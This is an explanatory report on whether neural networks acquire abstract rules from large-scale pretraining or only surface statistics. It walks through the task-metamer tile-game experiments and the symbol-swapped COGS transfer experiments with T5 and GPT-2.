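# Whether neural networks learn abstractions from large-scale pretraining, and how this is measured

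## What the claim says and what abstraction means

Researchers in artificial intelligence and cognitive science disagree about what large neural networks learn from their training data. Some hold that a fairly simple network, given enough varied data, learns abstractions, meaning structure that many concrete cases share and that a learner can reuse when the surface details change. Others hold that such a network learns statistical patterns that usually accompany the structure. A network that has learned the structure should keep working on unfamiliar cases, while one that has learned only the patterns may fail on them without warning. The disagreement is hard to settle because both kinds of network can score well on the same test.

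The example used throughout is a learner that is given one fact, that "ab" becomes "AB". The learner may store only that pair, or it may infer the rule that any two letters become their capitals. If it infers the rule, it can also answer for "cd" and "qx".

### Neural networks and pretraining

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in text or an image as a list of numbers, transforms the list through successive layers of simple arithmetic, and outputs an answer. Training normally starts with random weights. A program repeatedly compares the network's answers with the correct ones and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Nobody writes the rule for capitals into the network, so if the trained network contains that rule, the rule came from training.

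A network's architecture is the arrangement of its layers. In this debate, an architecture is "simple" if engineers have added no special parts to handle the abstract structure of the task, such as a store of symbols with explicit rules for combining them. A simple architecture can still be large.

For years the right answers came mostly from people, who labelled images or sentences by hand, and the cost of labelling limited the size of datasets. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) describes self-supervised learning, which avoids this limit by taking the right answers from the data itself. A program hides a word, as in "I like ___ sprouts", and the network has to predict it. This works with any text, so the dataset can include a large part of the internet. This first, general stage of training is called pretraining.

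After pretraining, developers can adapt the network to a particular task by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller, specific dataset, such as a few hundred letter pairs with their capitals. This changes the network's weights. In in-context learning, the user instead writes a few examples and a question into the model's input (the prompt), and the model picks up the task from them without any change to its weights. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, made in-context learning widely known.

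The natural comparison for any claim about pretraining is training from scratch, which starts from random weights and uses only the specific dataset. If two networks have the same architecture and get the same few hundred letter pairs, and only the pretrained one can then handle new pairs, the difference must come from pretraining. Without the second network, the architecture or the number of examples could also explain the success. Schneider (2022), in *Foundation models in brief*, notes that fine-tuning often beats training from scratch, and attributes this to what real-world tasks have in common. But tasks can share surface features as well as abstract ones. Two sets of photographs share edges and textures, for example, and a network could benefit from those without learning any abstract features.

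The example "ab" becomes "AB" fits several generalizations. A learner could answer "AB" to everything, capitalize both letters, or capitalize the first letter and then write the next capital in the alphabet. Which one it adopts depends on its own tendency to favour some generalizations over others, which researchers call its inductive bias. Some of this bias comes from the architecture. The older image networks that Schneider describes begin with small patches of a picture, which in effect assumes that neighbouring pixels matter most to each other. Strong assumptions let a network learn from fewer examples when they fit the task. Architectures with weaker assumptions learn more slowly, according to Bommasani and colleagues, but can absorb more data from more domains.

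Inductive bias can also come from earlier learning. Meta-learning aims to produce it by training a learner on many related tasks so that it learns new tasks of the same family quickly. For example, one task might capitalize letters, another might replace each letter with the next one in the alphabet, and a third might swap letters. After thousands of such tasks, the learner may need only one or two examples of a new one. Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning*, describe the hope that if the tasks share an abstract structure, the learner will acquire that structure as a bias without anyone building it in.

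Pretraining on ordinary text may do something similar by accident. Bommasani and colleagues cite a proposal by Xie and colleagues that in-context learning arises from the long-range coherence of documents. A page tends to stay on its subject, so predicting the next word well requires inferring what kind of page it is. The model would then use the same kind of inference on a prompt full of examples.

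### Three definitions of abstraction

*Quantitative aspects of the evolution of concepts* (Hull, 1920) reported what the biographical entry *Hull, Clark Leonard* counts as the first rigorous experiments on how people form concepts. Participants learned to associate a nonsense syllable with each series of Chinese characters that shared a radical, a component that recurs in many characters. The syllable stood for the concept and went with the radical rather than with any single character, so a participant who had picked out the radical could in principle name a new character that contained it. Hull called this process "generalizing abstraction". In Kumar and colleagues' summary of his view, people extract what several experiences have in common and apply it to later ones.

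In *A theory of abstraction*, Giunchiglia and Walsh (1992), who came to the topic from automated theorem proving, informally define abstraction as mapping one representation of a problem (the "ground" representation) onto a new one (the "abstract" representation). The mapping preserves certain desirable properties and makes the problem simpler to handle by throwing away details. For example, someone planning a trip from Trento to Edinburgh first thinks of the flights from Milan to London and from London to Edinburgh, and works out how to drive to Milan airport later.

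Giunchiglia and Walsh formally define an abstraction as a pair of formal systems, a ground system Σ₁ and an abstract system Σ₂, together with a computable function *f*. Each system has a language, Λ₁ or Λ₂, which is a set of well-formed statements, and *f* maps every statement in Λ₁ to a counterpart in Λ₂. They classify abstractions by how *f* affects provability. In a "theorem-increasing" abstraction, every provable ground statement has a provable counterpart, but the abstract system may also prove other statements. In a "theorem-decreasing" abstraction, every ground statement with a provable counterpart is itself provable. A "theorem-constant" abstraction has both properties.

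In the letter example, let the ground statements have the form "ab becomes AB", and let the correct ones be provable. Suppose that *f* replaces each small letter with the word "small" and each capital with the word "capital". Then "ab becomes AB" and the false statement "ab becomes XY" both turn into the plausible-looking rule "small small becomes capital capital". The mapping is theorem-increasing because it discards so much detail that a false statement now has a provable counterpart. A better mapping records, for each position, only whether the output is the capital of the input. The correct statement then becomes "yes, yes" and the false one "no, no", so no false statement has a provable counterpart. Abstraction therefore requires forgetting details, which is the easier part, while keeping the right relation, here the one between each letter and its own capital.

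In this theory, someone supplies both representations, but a neural network trained on raw text isn't given them. In *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, Mitchell (2021) considers it a serious omission to leave out how representations are built. She discusses programs that find analogies between logical descriptions that people or other programs have prepared in advance. People, however, can treat "bridge" as an object, an attribute of the Golden Gate, or a relation between two shores, depending on the situation. She argues that building a representation and mapping it onto another are parts of a single process.

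Mitchell defines abstraction more broadly, as extending a concept to new situations through analogy. For example, people extend the concept of a bridge over a river to a bridge loan, the bridge of a song, or bridging the gender gap. Suppose we extend the letter example by asking what a small circle and a small square become. Many people would probably answer a large circle and a large square. No rule about letters covers shapes, so the answer depends on seeing that a capital relates to its small letter roughly as a large shape relates to a small one. In 2021, Mitchell judged that no AI system of the time came anywhere near humanlike abstraction or analogy.

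This report uses what the definitions have in common. An abstraction is structure that many concrete cases share and that a learner can reuse in cases with different surface details. The word also refers to the process of extracting that structure. An abstract rule is a rule over variables or relations, such as "copy the shape", "the two objects match" or "each letter becomes its capital". A surface pattern is a regularity tied to the particular symbols, images or formats of one task. It is called a shortcut when it produces right answers on a test meant to measure the abstract rule.

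Kumar and colleagues add a common assumption, which they trace to Giunchiglia and Walsh, that the process generating the cases is simpler than a description of the resulting statistics. For example, the capital rule can be written in one line, while a full table of two-letter inputs has 676 entries.

### Where the claim comes from

The usual citation for the claim is a 2021 survey by Bommasani and colleagues, a group of more than a hundred people at Stanford University. They introduced the term "foundation model" for "any model that is trained on broad data", generally by self-supervision at scale, and that people can adapt to a wide range of later tasks. They explain why such models matter in terms of homogenization, meaning that many applications are built on the same few models, and emergence, meaning that a system's behaviour is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed".

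"On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" describes the history of machine learning as a growth in what emerges from training. In early machine learning, algorithms inferred how to do a task from examples, so programmers no longer specified it. With deep learning, the features that a network uses for its predictions emerged as well. With foundation models, in-context learning emerged too. GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion, could take up a task from a prompt, though its developers had neither trained it specifically for this nor expected it.

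Emergence in this sense concerns only the origin of a behaviour, so an emergent behaviour need not involve abstraction. A network can find either a shortcut or a rule by itself, and both count as emergent.

The chapters of "On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" (Bommasani et al.) have different writers, whose views on abstraction differ. The chapter on reasoning comes closest to the claim. In its example, planning the synthesis of a drug molecule and proving a theorem in propositional logic both involve building a tree of steps. Bommasani and colleagues believe that a foundation model can learn such shared structure once, as "meta-knowledge", so that adaptation only has to supply the new task's vocabulary. This is nearly a definition of abstraction, but they offer it largely as an expectation.

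The chapter on language is much more skeptical, saying that foundation models "often do not acquire the systematic abstractions that we expect from humans". A model may produce a grammatical construction correctly once and then use it inconsistently, especially when the subject matter changes.

Evidence on robustness is mixed. CLIP, a model pretrained on a diverse set of images with text, and a standard image network both reached 76% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On sketches of the same kinds of objects, CLIP's accuracy was 35 percentage points higher. Abstraction should produce this kind of gain when surface details change. But models can also rely on spurious correlations, such as grass in the background that happens to predict a cow. If the pretraining data contain the same correlation, more data of that kind may not stop the model from relying on it.

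Kumar and colleagues' experiment used task metamers, which match the statistics of rule-generated tasks but do not come from the rule, and they concluded that their networks leaned towards the statistics. In the discussion, they cite the report for a single sentence, which suggests that perhaps "a simple architecture can acquire the ability to learn abstraction" if it trains on large-scale datasets. They add that such systems are hard to interpret and that it is hard to quantify how far they have learned abstractions. Stated as a possibility, the claim is a reasonable conjecture, but the report does not demonstrate it. The experiment did not test it either, because the networks had trained only on the experiment's own small game.

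### Three readings of the claim

People who say that large-scale pretraining gives a network abstractions may mean different things. One is that the pretrained model already holds particular abstractions. Capitalization is a likely example, because many words appear in ordinary text both with and without a capital, and a network that has learned how the two forms are related can predict such text better. Such a model could answer "cd" with "CD" straight away, but it would be recalling a rule it already knew, so its success would not show how it handles a rule that was absent from its training data.

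The claim can also mean that pretraining has made the model better at learning new abstractions, as the wording of Kumar and colleagues suggests. To test this, a researcher has to invent a rule, preferably over invented symbols, and compare how many examples a pretrained network and one trained from scratch need to learn it. One experiment takes this approach with artificial grammars, keeping the rules the same and changing the symbols. A model could pass this test and still lack many familiar abstractions, or have many familiar ones and be slow to learn anything new.

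The remaining reading is that broad data caused the difference. Comparing a pretrained network with one trained from scratch does not establish this by itself, because the pretrained network has usually also had far more data and training steps, and it is often larger. To isolate the effect of breadth, a researcher would have to keep the amount of data and the architecture fixed and vary only the diversity of the data.

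More varied pretraining data does not always improve performance. Bommasani and colleagues cite work by Cole and colleagues in which a network pretrained only on iNaturalist, a collection of animal and plant images, did better after fine-tuning than one pretrained on iNaturalist plus 750,000 other images. This result concerns accuracy in one domain and does not show whether either network learned abstractions.

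### Why a high score is not enough

Suppose a researcher trains a network to capitalize pairs of neighbouring letters in the alphabet, such as "ab" and "bc". She trains it on 20 of the 25 pairs and tests it on the other five, and it gets all five right. The network may have learned the rule, which is to capitalize both letters. It may also ignore the second letter, capitalize the first, and write the next capital in the alphabet. Both methods give the same output for every pair of neighbours, so testing on more of these pairs can't show which one the network uses. Testing on "ax" can, because the rule gives "AX" and the shortcut gives "AB". Researchers call this an out-of-distribution test because its inputs differ systematically from the training data.

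A model trained on much of the internet is harder to test, because researchers can seldom be sure that an input is new to it. The test question, or a close variant, may have been in the pretraining data. A perfect score on capitals could therefore come from memory, from an abstraction the model already had, or from one it formed from the prompt. The score also doesn't show whether the breadth of the data, its quantity or the architecture was responsible.

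Early results on arithmetic are hard to interpret. Schneider reports that GPT-3 could add and subtract two-digit numbers, but its accuracy fell below 80% at three digits. Column addition works the same way with three digits as with two, so the drop suggests that the model relied on patterns tied to familiar numbers. It does not prove this, since a person who knows the procedure also makes more mistakes in longer sums. Later models do such sums easily, but their better scores do not settle whether the mechanism inside the model resembles addition or is merely correlated with it, a question Bommasani and colleagues had already raised.

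Low scores can also mislead, because a model may have an ability that a poorly designed test doesn't reveal. Bommasani and colleagues point out that GPT-3 could produce coherent text or nonsense depending on the prompt, and that two similar prompts asking for the mood of a film review gave different accuracies. A low score may also reflect the harness, the software that controls what the model sees, remembers and can do during a test.

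The usual remedy is a controlled synthetic task. The researcher writes the generating rule, so she knows exactly what following it would look like. She can then change the surface details and the rule separately and see which change affects the score. If she invents the symbols, neither the pretrained network nor the one trained from scratch can have stored the answers. Kumar and colleagues' metamers go further by keeping the statistics close to those of the original task while removing the rule from the process that generates it.

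Such tight control limits what these tests can show. A rule that fits on a small grid or in a string of invented letters is very different from the concept of a bridge, which Mitchell extends to a song or a loan, and a network could do well on one and badly on the other.

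## Telling a learned rule from learned statistics

A network that does well on a controlled synthetic task may have learned only the statistical regularities that the task's rule produces, not the rule itself. Kumar and colleagues built task metamers, which keep a task's statistics but not its rule, to separate the two possibilities. The name comes from colour vision, where metamers are lights that mix different wavelengths but look the same. A learner that relies on the rule should do worse on the metamers, where the rule no longer helps, while one that relies on the statistics should do about equally well on both.

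### The tile game

The player sees a 7 by 7 grid with one red tile showing and the rest covered. Clicking a covered tile shows whether it is red or blue. The game ends when the player has found every red tile, and a good player uncovers few blue ones. The networks received a reward of +1 for a red tile, +10 for the last red tile, −1 for a blue tile and −2 for clicking a tile that was already uncovered.

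Each arrangement of red tiles is one task, and each rule generates many arrangements. Four of the eight rules come from *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book in which Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert described patterns that are hard for the simplest neural networks. In "copy", the same 3 by 3 pattern appears twice. In "symmetry", one half of the pattern mirrors the other. In "rectangle", the red tiles form a rectangle, and in "connected" they form a closed loop. The other four rules produce trees, pyramids, crosses and zigzags.

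To make a symmetry board, a program picks a row or column as the axis and colours one tile on it red. Four times over, it then adds a red neighbour on one side of the axis, together with its mirror image on the other. Suppose that the axis is column 4 and that a player has reached this position:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| B | · | red | blue | · | · | · | · |
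| C | · | red | red | blue | · | · | · |
| D | · | blue | red | red | red | · | · |
| E | · | · | blue | · | · | · | · |
| F | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| G | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |

Only column 4 is consistent with the open tiles as the axis. If the axis were column 3, for example, C4 would mirror C2 and would have to be red. Every other row or column fails in a similar way or puts a mirror image off the board. The remaining red tiles are therefore B6, C5 and C6. A player who follows the rule can safely click C6, although it touches no open tile.

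A player who has learned only that red tiles tend to touch other red tiles has no reason to click C6. To this player, E5 looks better than C5, because both touch the red tile D5 but C5 also touches a blue one. But E5 has to be blue, because its mirror image, E3, is blue.

Kumar and colleagues saw this kind of mistake. On a half-finished symmetry board, their network tended to click a tile that had to be blue under the rule, while most of the ten people who played the same position clicked one that had to be red. On a copy board, half the people clicked a tile that had to be red, while the network did not click anywhere near the second copy. They took these positions from rules where the network's scores on rule-made boards and metamers were especially far apart, so they don't measure how common the mistake is.

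### Making the metamers

For each rule, the researchers trained a small network, with three layers of 49 units, to fill in a hidden tile from the other 48. Some language models learn from text in the same way, by filling in hidden words. The small networks typically reached 95 to 99% accuracy.

The researchers then used these networks to generate new boards by Gibbs sampling, a standard way to draw samples when one knows only how each part depends on the rest. The procedure starts with a board where each tile is randomly red or blue, with equal odds. It hides one tile, and the network estimates the probability that this tile is red, given all the others. The procedure then colours the tile red with that probability and blue otherwise. Doing this once for every tile, in random order, makes one sweep. After 20 sweeps, or 980 such decisions, the board is a finished metamer.

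The board needs enough sweeps to stop depending on its random start. Kumar and colleagues cite a result on random walks that requires well over ¼ *n* log *n* steps for *n* tiles. They calculate this threshold as about 20 steps for 49 tiles, far below the 980 used, but the result applies to a plain random walk. Here the colour of each tile depends heavily on the others, which can make the process much slower to settle.

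As a "sanity check", they compared three statistics of the rule-made boards and the metamers:

- The first-order statistic adds one for every red tile and subtracts one for every blue tile. The finished symmetry board above has 9 red and 40 blue tiles, which gives −31.
- The second-order statistic is the number of neighbouring pairs with the same colour minus the number with different colours. The board has 84 such pairs, of which 64 match and 20 don't, which gives 44.
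- The third-order statistic does the same for triples, meaning a tile, its neighbour and that neighbour's neighbour.

The two kinds of board did not differ significantly, except in two of the second- and third-order statistics of the pyramid and symmetry boards.

### How people and networks performed

Kumar and colleagues recruited 800 people online and assigned 50 to each of 16 conditions. Each rule had two conditions, one with boards made by the rule and one with their metamers. Everyone played 24 boards without training. The main artificial player was a recurrent meta-learner, a network that carries information from one move to the next and so can adapt during a game while its weights stay fixed. The researchers trained separate networks on each kind of board for two million games, then tested them on the boards that people had played. They scored every player against a policy that clicks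 at random next to red tiles, to correct for differences in difficulty between boards.

Over all eight rules combined, people did better on the rule-made boards than on the metamers, and the networks did better on the metamers (p < 0.001 for both differences). The results for individual rules, in the study's supplement, are less uniform. In this table, "neither" means the difference was not significant.

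| Rule | People did better on | Recurrent network did better on | Who did better on rule-made boards | Who did better on metamers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | rule-made | metamers | people | network |
| Symmetry | neither | metamers | neither | network |
| Rectangle | rule-made | rule-made | people | network |
| Connected | rule-made | metamers | people | network |
| Tree | rule-made | neither | network | network |
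| Pyramid | rule-made | metamers | people | network |
| Cross | rule-made | rule-made | neither | people |
| Zigzag | rule-made | neither | people | network |

The network did significantly better on metamers for only four of the eight rules. For rectangles and crosses it did better on the boards that followed the rule, and Kumar and colleagues take this as a sign that it could learn some abstractions. They also write in the main text that people beat the network on rule-made boards for seven rules, all except cross. But the supplement shows this for only five rules, and it shows the network ahead on trees.

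On the metamers, the network beat people for seven of the eight rules, but its overall lead was not significant (p = 0.341). People did so much better on the cross metamers that this nearly cancelled the network's lead on the other seven. The idea that people are better with rules and networks with statistics therefore holds for most of the rules, but the overall averages support only the claim about people.

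Networks trained only on rule-made boards also played the metamers. In one version, a single network trained on all eight rules together. For seven of the rules, it did at least as well on the metamers as on the rule-made boards, even though it had never seen a metamer in training. Whatever it had learned carried over to boards that mostly broke the rules.

Three other architectures gave the same overall result: the recurrent network with an added memory of past moves, a transformer (the architecture behind current language models), and CoRelNet, which compares every tile with every other and is therefore biased toward learning relations. Each trained for eight million games and did significantly better on metamers, both overall and on six of the eight individual rules. But the exceptions differed from the recurrent network's. All three did better on rule-made "connected" boards, where the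 recurrent network had done better on metamers, and none repeated its success with rectangles and crosses. So the experiment does not identify a fixed set of rules that neural networks can or cannot learn.

### Does it follow that networks learn statistics and not rules?

Kumar and colleagues call their results "preliminary evidence" that many networks are predisposed to learn statistical patterns. Drawing that conclusion from the scores requires three assumptions, each open to doubt: that the metamers match the rule-made boards in everything except the rule, that statistics and rules are separate things to learn, and that the comparison with people is fair.

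The three statistics cannot establish whether the metamers match in everything else. Swapping the colours of two tiles on the finished symmetry board, so that B6 becomes blue and E5 becomes red, leaves the first- and second-order statistics the same and changes the number of single-coloured triples by one out of 214. But the swap breaks the symmetry and makes clicking E5 correct. The statistics barely change because they count only tiles that are next to each other or two steps apart, while C2 and its mirror image C6 are four columns apart. The network that generated the metamers had access to the whole board, so the metamers may match in many other ways, but the statistics don't show which.

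Work on text suggests that networks can use statistics of a much higher order than the tile experiment checked. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, made "clones" of a collection of simple stories. Each clone kept only the interactions among up to a chosen number of words. The third-order clone, limited to interactions among three words, contains the line "He was very hungry lion the with not could play the ball". The researchers trained transformers from scratch on the original stories and tested them on the clones during training. The error on the three-word clone soon levelled off, while the error on a clone with interactions among up to 33 words kept falling until training ended.

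The tile networks' scores are also evidence against a perfect statistical match between the two kinds of board. If the metamers had all the statistics that a network can use, a network that relied on statistics would score the same on both. These networks scored higher on the metamers, so the metamers must contain something that makes them easier for networks. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the network that drew the metamers may have left statistics in them that other networks pick up more easily than people do. If so, part of the result only shows that networks do well on boards drawn by a network.

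An earlier version of the experiment helps with this problem. Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines*, used boards with chains, trees and loops, and generated matching control boards in the same way, with a network. Some of the control boards happened to obey the rules. People did significantly better on these than on the other control boards, and the networks being tested did not. Because all the control boards came from a network, their origin can't explain this difference in people's performance. I find this the most convincing evidence that people were using the rules. The result for the tested networks is weaker, since the lack of a significant difference may only mean that there were too few boards to detect one.

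A complete statistical description of the symmetry boards would include the symmetry. On a finished board, the colour of a hidden tile away from the axis follows from the colour of its mirror image, so a network that filled in hidden tiles perfectly would have to track that relation. Given a symmetric board, it would restore each of these tiles to its original colour, and the board would stay symmetric. The metamers break the rule because the network makes mistakes, or because sampling starts from random boards unlike any it trained on. The experiment therefore compares what a small network captures about the boards with what it misses, which is a narrower contrast than statistics versus rules.

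Kumar and colleagues distinguish a learned rule from learned statistics by its simplicity, and expect a learner with the simpler rule to generalize more reliably to new cases. This is reasonable, but it should be tested on cases where the old statistics no longer apply, such as a symmetry board with 15 rows and columns. Testing on more 7 by 7 boards is a weaker check, because a sufficiently detailed table of statistics would also work there.

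"Pattern matching" may not be the opposite of abstraction. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) replaced most or all of the content words in passages with nonsense. Large language models could still recover much of the meaning, and translated "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" as "He dragged a spare chair". The paper attributes this to structural patterns in the text. If that is right, some patterns are themselves abstract, because they remain when nearly all the content words are replaced.

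The networks started from random weights and learned only from the tile game. People had no practice at the game, but they had seen rectangles, crosses and pyramids all their lives, which Kumar and colleagues mention as a possible reason for people's advantage. The difference in scores could therefore come from experience, from how people and networks learn, or from both.

In the 2020 study, the network lost to people on the control boards until its first layer was replaced with a convolutional one, which builds in a bias towards relations between nearby tiles. The network then beat people on those boards, but people still did better on the rule-made boards. Their advantage there therefore can't be explained by the network simply being a worse player, though people bring more to the game than a bias towards nearby tiles.

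None of these networks were pretrained on broad data, so their results are only a baseline for training from scratch on a narrow task. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues already acknowledged that richer training might be enough, though they thought it might require a prohibitive amount of data.

### Adding language and programs to the training

Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022), in *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*, tried to give a small network some of the inductive biases people bring to the game. They first produced boards that reflect human expectations, using Gibbs sampling with people in place of the network. Each of 272 participants saw 4 by 4 boards with one tile covered and chose the colour that would make the board fit "a very simple rule". The next participant received the result with a different tile covered. A small network then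 learned to fill in the tiles of the resulting boards with over 99% accuracy, and the researchers used it to generate a set of control boards.

A recurrent network that had trained only on the human boards did better on the control boards, while people did better on the human ones. The researchers then gave the network a second job during training. Besides playing, it had to predict a list of numbers that represented the hidden board. The quantity that training reduces became

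loss = *L*(game) + *c* × *L*(description),

where *L*(game) measures how badly the network plays, *L*(description) is the average squared error in its prediction, and *c* sets how much the second job counts.

The result depended on where the description came from. In one version, people had described the boards in their own words, often with concepts such as lines, shapes and letters, and RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, turned each description into numbers. The network now did better on human boards than on control boards, as people do, and it did worse on the control boards than before (p = 0.021). In another version, the text listed the row and column of every red tile, and RoBERTa processed it the same way. That network improved on both kinds of board but still did better on the control boards.

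Training on programs gave a similar result. DreamCoder, a system that searches for short programs, wrote instructions for drawing each board with a pen. The network did significantly better on human boards when it was trained on representations from a version of DreamCoder that could save useful pieces of code, such as one for a U shape, as new commands. Without saved commands, the difference was not significant (p = 0.11). Training the network to predict the plain board, with no language or program, also did not produce a human-like preference.

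These results show that an ordinary recurrent network can acquire a more human-like bias without special parts for handling rules. They also suggest that RoBERTa's pretraining on a lot of text was not enough by itself, because its representations produced the human-like pattern only when the descriptions contained people's concepts. However, the human boards had no known generating rule, so a preference for them shows that the network's bias partly matches people's. This is weaker evidence than following a rule that the researcher has specified.

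### Metamers and pretrained models

No study appears to have tested a large pretrained model on task metamers the way Kumar and colleagues tested their small networks. (Task metamers are different from the *model metamers* in research on vision and hearing. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* uses that term for artificial images and sounds that produce nearly the same activity inside a network as natural ones.) A direct test would give both kinds of board to a pretrained model and to the same architecture trained from scratch. It would also need some unfamiliar rules, because a language model's training text already covers pyramids and symmetry.

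The closest work on pretrained models concerns text. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) reports tests of Pythia, a family of language models saved at many stages of training. The researchers generated text that matched the training data only in the frequencies of single tokens (words or pieces of words) or of short runs of up to four, and measured how well each saved copy predicted it. According to a summary by Rende and colleagues, the models learned the frequencies of single tokens first and then those of pairs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, describes the same order, with more complex structure learned later. This fits the finding that networks readily learn simple statistics, but a model that learns those first may still learn a rule later.

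*Comparing Abstraction in Humans and Large Language Models Using Multimodal Serial Reproduction* (Kumar, Marjieh and colleagues, 2024) did give a large pretrained model, GPT-4, the 7 by 7 boards, though without metamers. It had people and GPT-4 pass boards along a chain, as in the game of telephone. In some chains each player reproduced the board directly, and in others players alternated between describing a board in words and drawing one from a description. Passing through language made the boards simpler, more so for people than for GPT-4. The researchers infer that GPT-4 relies on language-like representations even when it sees only images. But GPT-4 had to write out every board as ones and zeros, so even its image-only chains passed through text. The study compares the patterns that people and GPT-4 favour, and does not test whether either can work out a rule.

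Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, set the rule against the statistics, rather than removing the rule and keeping the statistics as metamers do. They described invented languages to several large language models, choosing combinations of features that are rare or unknown in real languages, so that familiar patterns would often lead to the wrong answer. Across three families of tasks, the models' answers shifted in the direction the descriptions required, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. This is good evidence that pretrained models can do more than repeat common surface patterns. But the models received the rules in plain words, whereas the players of the tile game had to work them out from the boards.

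## Transfer to a task with the same rules and different symbols

Metamers keep a task's statistics and remove its rule, whereas a transfer test keeps the rule and replaces the symbols, so that what a network has learned about particular symbols no longer helps. *Does Deep Learning Learn to Abstract?* (An, Lin and colleagues, 2023) uses this test on pretrained language models and is the source of the example in which "ab" becomes "AB". A network that has learned to capitalize one set of letters, and has not just stored the pairs, should learn to capitalize a second set more easily.

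### The three training procedures

An and colleagues define an abstract concept by its effect on later learning. Suppose that tasks A and B share their rules and have no symbols in common. If training on A makes a network better at B, the network has carried something over, and it can't be a pattern tied to A's symbols. Applying the definition takes only test scores, from three procedures:

- ↑B: train the network on B and test it on B.
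- A ⇒ B: train it on A first, then fine-tune it on B and test it on B.
- C ⇒ B: do the same with a contrast task C in place of A. C has A's symbols but different rules.

The gain from A is

Δ(A ⇒ B) = score(A ⇒ B) − score(↑B),

and the gain from C, Δ(C ⇒ B), replaces A with C in the same formula.

A large gain from A means that the network did not learn everything it needed from B's own examples. An and colleagues left room for such a gain by choosing training examples for B that omit part of the rules, then testing the network on that part. But extra training of any kind, or practice at writing long outputs, might also help. The contrast task, C, controls for this because it matches A in symbols, number of examples, length and training time. If A helps a lot and C does not, the likely reason is the rules, since only they differ.

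### Building the tasks from COGS

In all three tasks, the network translates sentences into formulas. In *COGS*, Kim and Linzen (2020) generated sentences from a small English grammar and paired each with a formula for its meaning. An and colleagues kept the grammar but simplified the formulas, so that each verb has its participants in brackets and the clauses form a chain.

Task B uses the original English words. For task A, the researchers replaced the nouns, verbs and conjunctions with words sampled from a dictionary-like list, many of them rare. Task C has the same input sentences as A, but the order of the output is reversed. These examples are partly shortened:

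| Data | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Task A | soke incurve huave the soon upon | INCURVE (SOKE) LG UPON (SOON) |
| Task C | soke incurve huave the soon upon | (SOON) UPON LG (SOKE) INCURVE |
| Task B, training | Emma liked that a girl saw | LIKE (EMMA) CCOMP SEE (GIRL) |
| Task B, test | Emma admired that Daniel liked that a lion froze | ADMIRE (EMMA) CCOMP LIKE (DANIEL) CCOMP FREEZE (LION) |

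Here "huave" replaces "that", "soon" is used as a noun, and "upon" as a verb. The words "the" and "a", the full stop and the brackets are not replaced, but A and C share them equally, so they can't explain a difference between the two.

B's training examples are the 24,155 from COGS, which nest clauses at most two levels deep and attach phrases such as "beside a bed" only to objects. One test uses clauses nested up to 12 levels deep, and the other attaches such phrases to subjects, as in "The baby on a tray in the house screamed". Task A's 34,175 examples contain both kinds of structure, but with different words. The network therefore has to use structures with B's words that it has seen only with A's, rather than work out deeper structures for itself.

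### Pretrained and random networks

An and colleagues tested T5-Base, a Google model with about 220 million weights, and GPT2-Medium, an OpenAI model with 345 million. Both are tiny next to current models. The researchers also ran the procedures on networks with the same architectures but random starting weights. An answer counted only if it matched the correct formula exactly. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the two tests:

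| Network | B only | A, then B | C, then B |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, pretrained | 18.7 | 71.9 | 16.0 |
| T5, random start | 4.7 | 6.7 | 5.8 |
| GPT-2, pretrained | 8.0 | 47.9 | 8.1 |
| GPT-2, random start | 5.1 | 6.8 | 4.7 |

Practice on A raised the pretrained T5's accuracy by 53.2 percentage points, while practice on C lowered it slightly. GPT-2 shows the same pattern. So the pretrained networks learned something from A that did not depend on A's nouns and verbs.

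The random networks matter most for the claim about pretraining. They learned task A well, scoring above 98% on sentences they had not trained on, but gained only about two points on B. On the deeply nested clauses, training on A raised the random T5's score from 0.1% to 1.0%. The scores on A alone would not have shown how little this training helped on B.

An and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other kinds of rule. In one, the network had to judge whether a logical expression was true or false. Tasks A and B used the same operator symbols, but the expressions in A formed a chain and those in B a branching tree. T5's score on B rose from 70.1% to 88.9% after training on A, but only to 71.2% after training on C. This is weaker evidence of abstraction than the grammar result, because the network could learn what each symbol means in A and reuse that in B.

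The other was translation, with German to French as task A and English to Romanian as task B. The network was fine-tuned on short sentences and tested on long ones using BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. T5's score rose from 24.0 to 35.1 when it was trained on A first, and to 26.2 when it was trained on C first. The gain is smaller than with the artificial grammar, as expected when the two tasks share their rules only loosely.

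### Size, data and the course of training

Larger pretrained models transferred more. On the nested clauses, the small, base and large versions of T5 reached 34.4%, 88.2% and 94.0% after practice on A. The smallest GPT-2 reached only 3.5%, compared with 68.7% for the large one. The smallest GPT-2 was also pretrained, so pretraining alone was not enough.

Adding data to task A helped mostly up to a few thousand examples. T5-Base gained about 50 points as the number of examples grew from roughly 300 to 3,400, and only about five more from there to 680,000. Variety in the symbols also helped. T5-Base reached 66.5% with a single conjunction in task A and 88.4% with 16 different ones, but adding more made little further difference. A plausible explanation is that a network trained on the same structure with many different words is less likely to tie the structure to any of them.

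Transfer was also a matter of degree, so the network did not carry over a single all-or-nothing rule. An and colleagues changed task A's output rules only partly, for example by reversing the word order inside each clause but leaving the clauses in place. T5 then reached 33.5% on the nested clauses, compared with 88.2% when the rules were identical and 23.1% when it trained on B alone. When they instead added superfluous words to A's input sentences, accuracy was 86.0%, almost the same as with identical rules.

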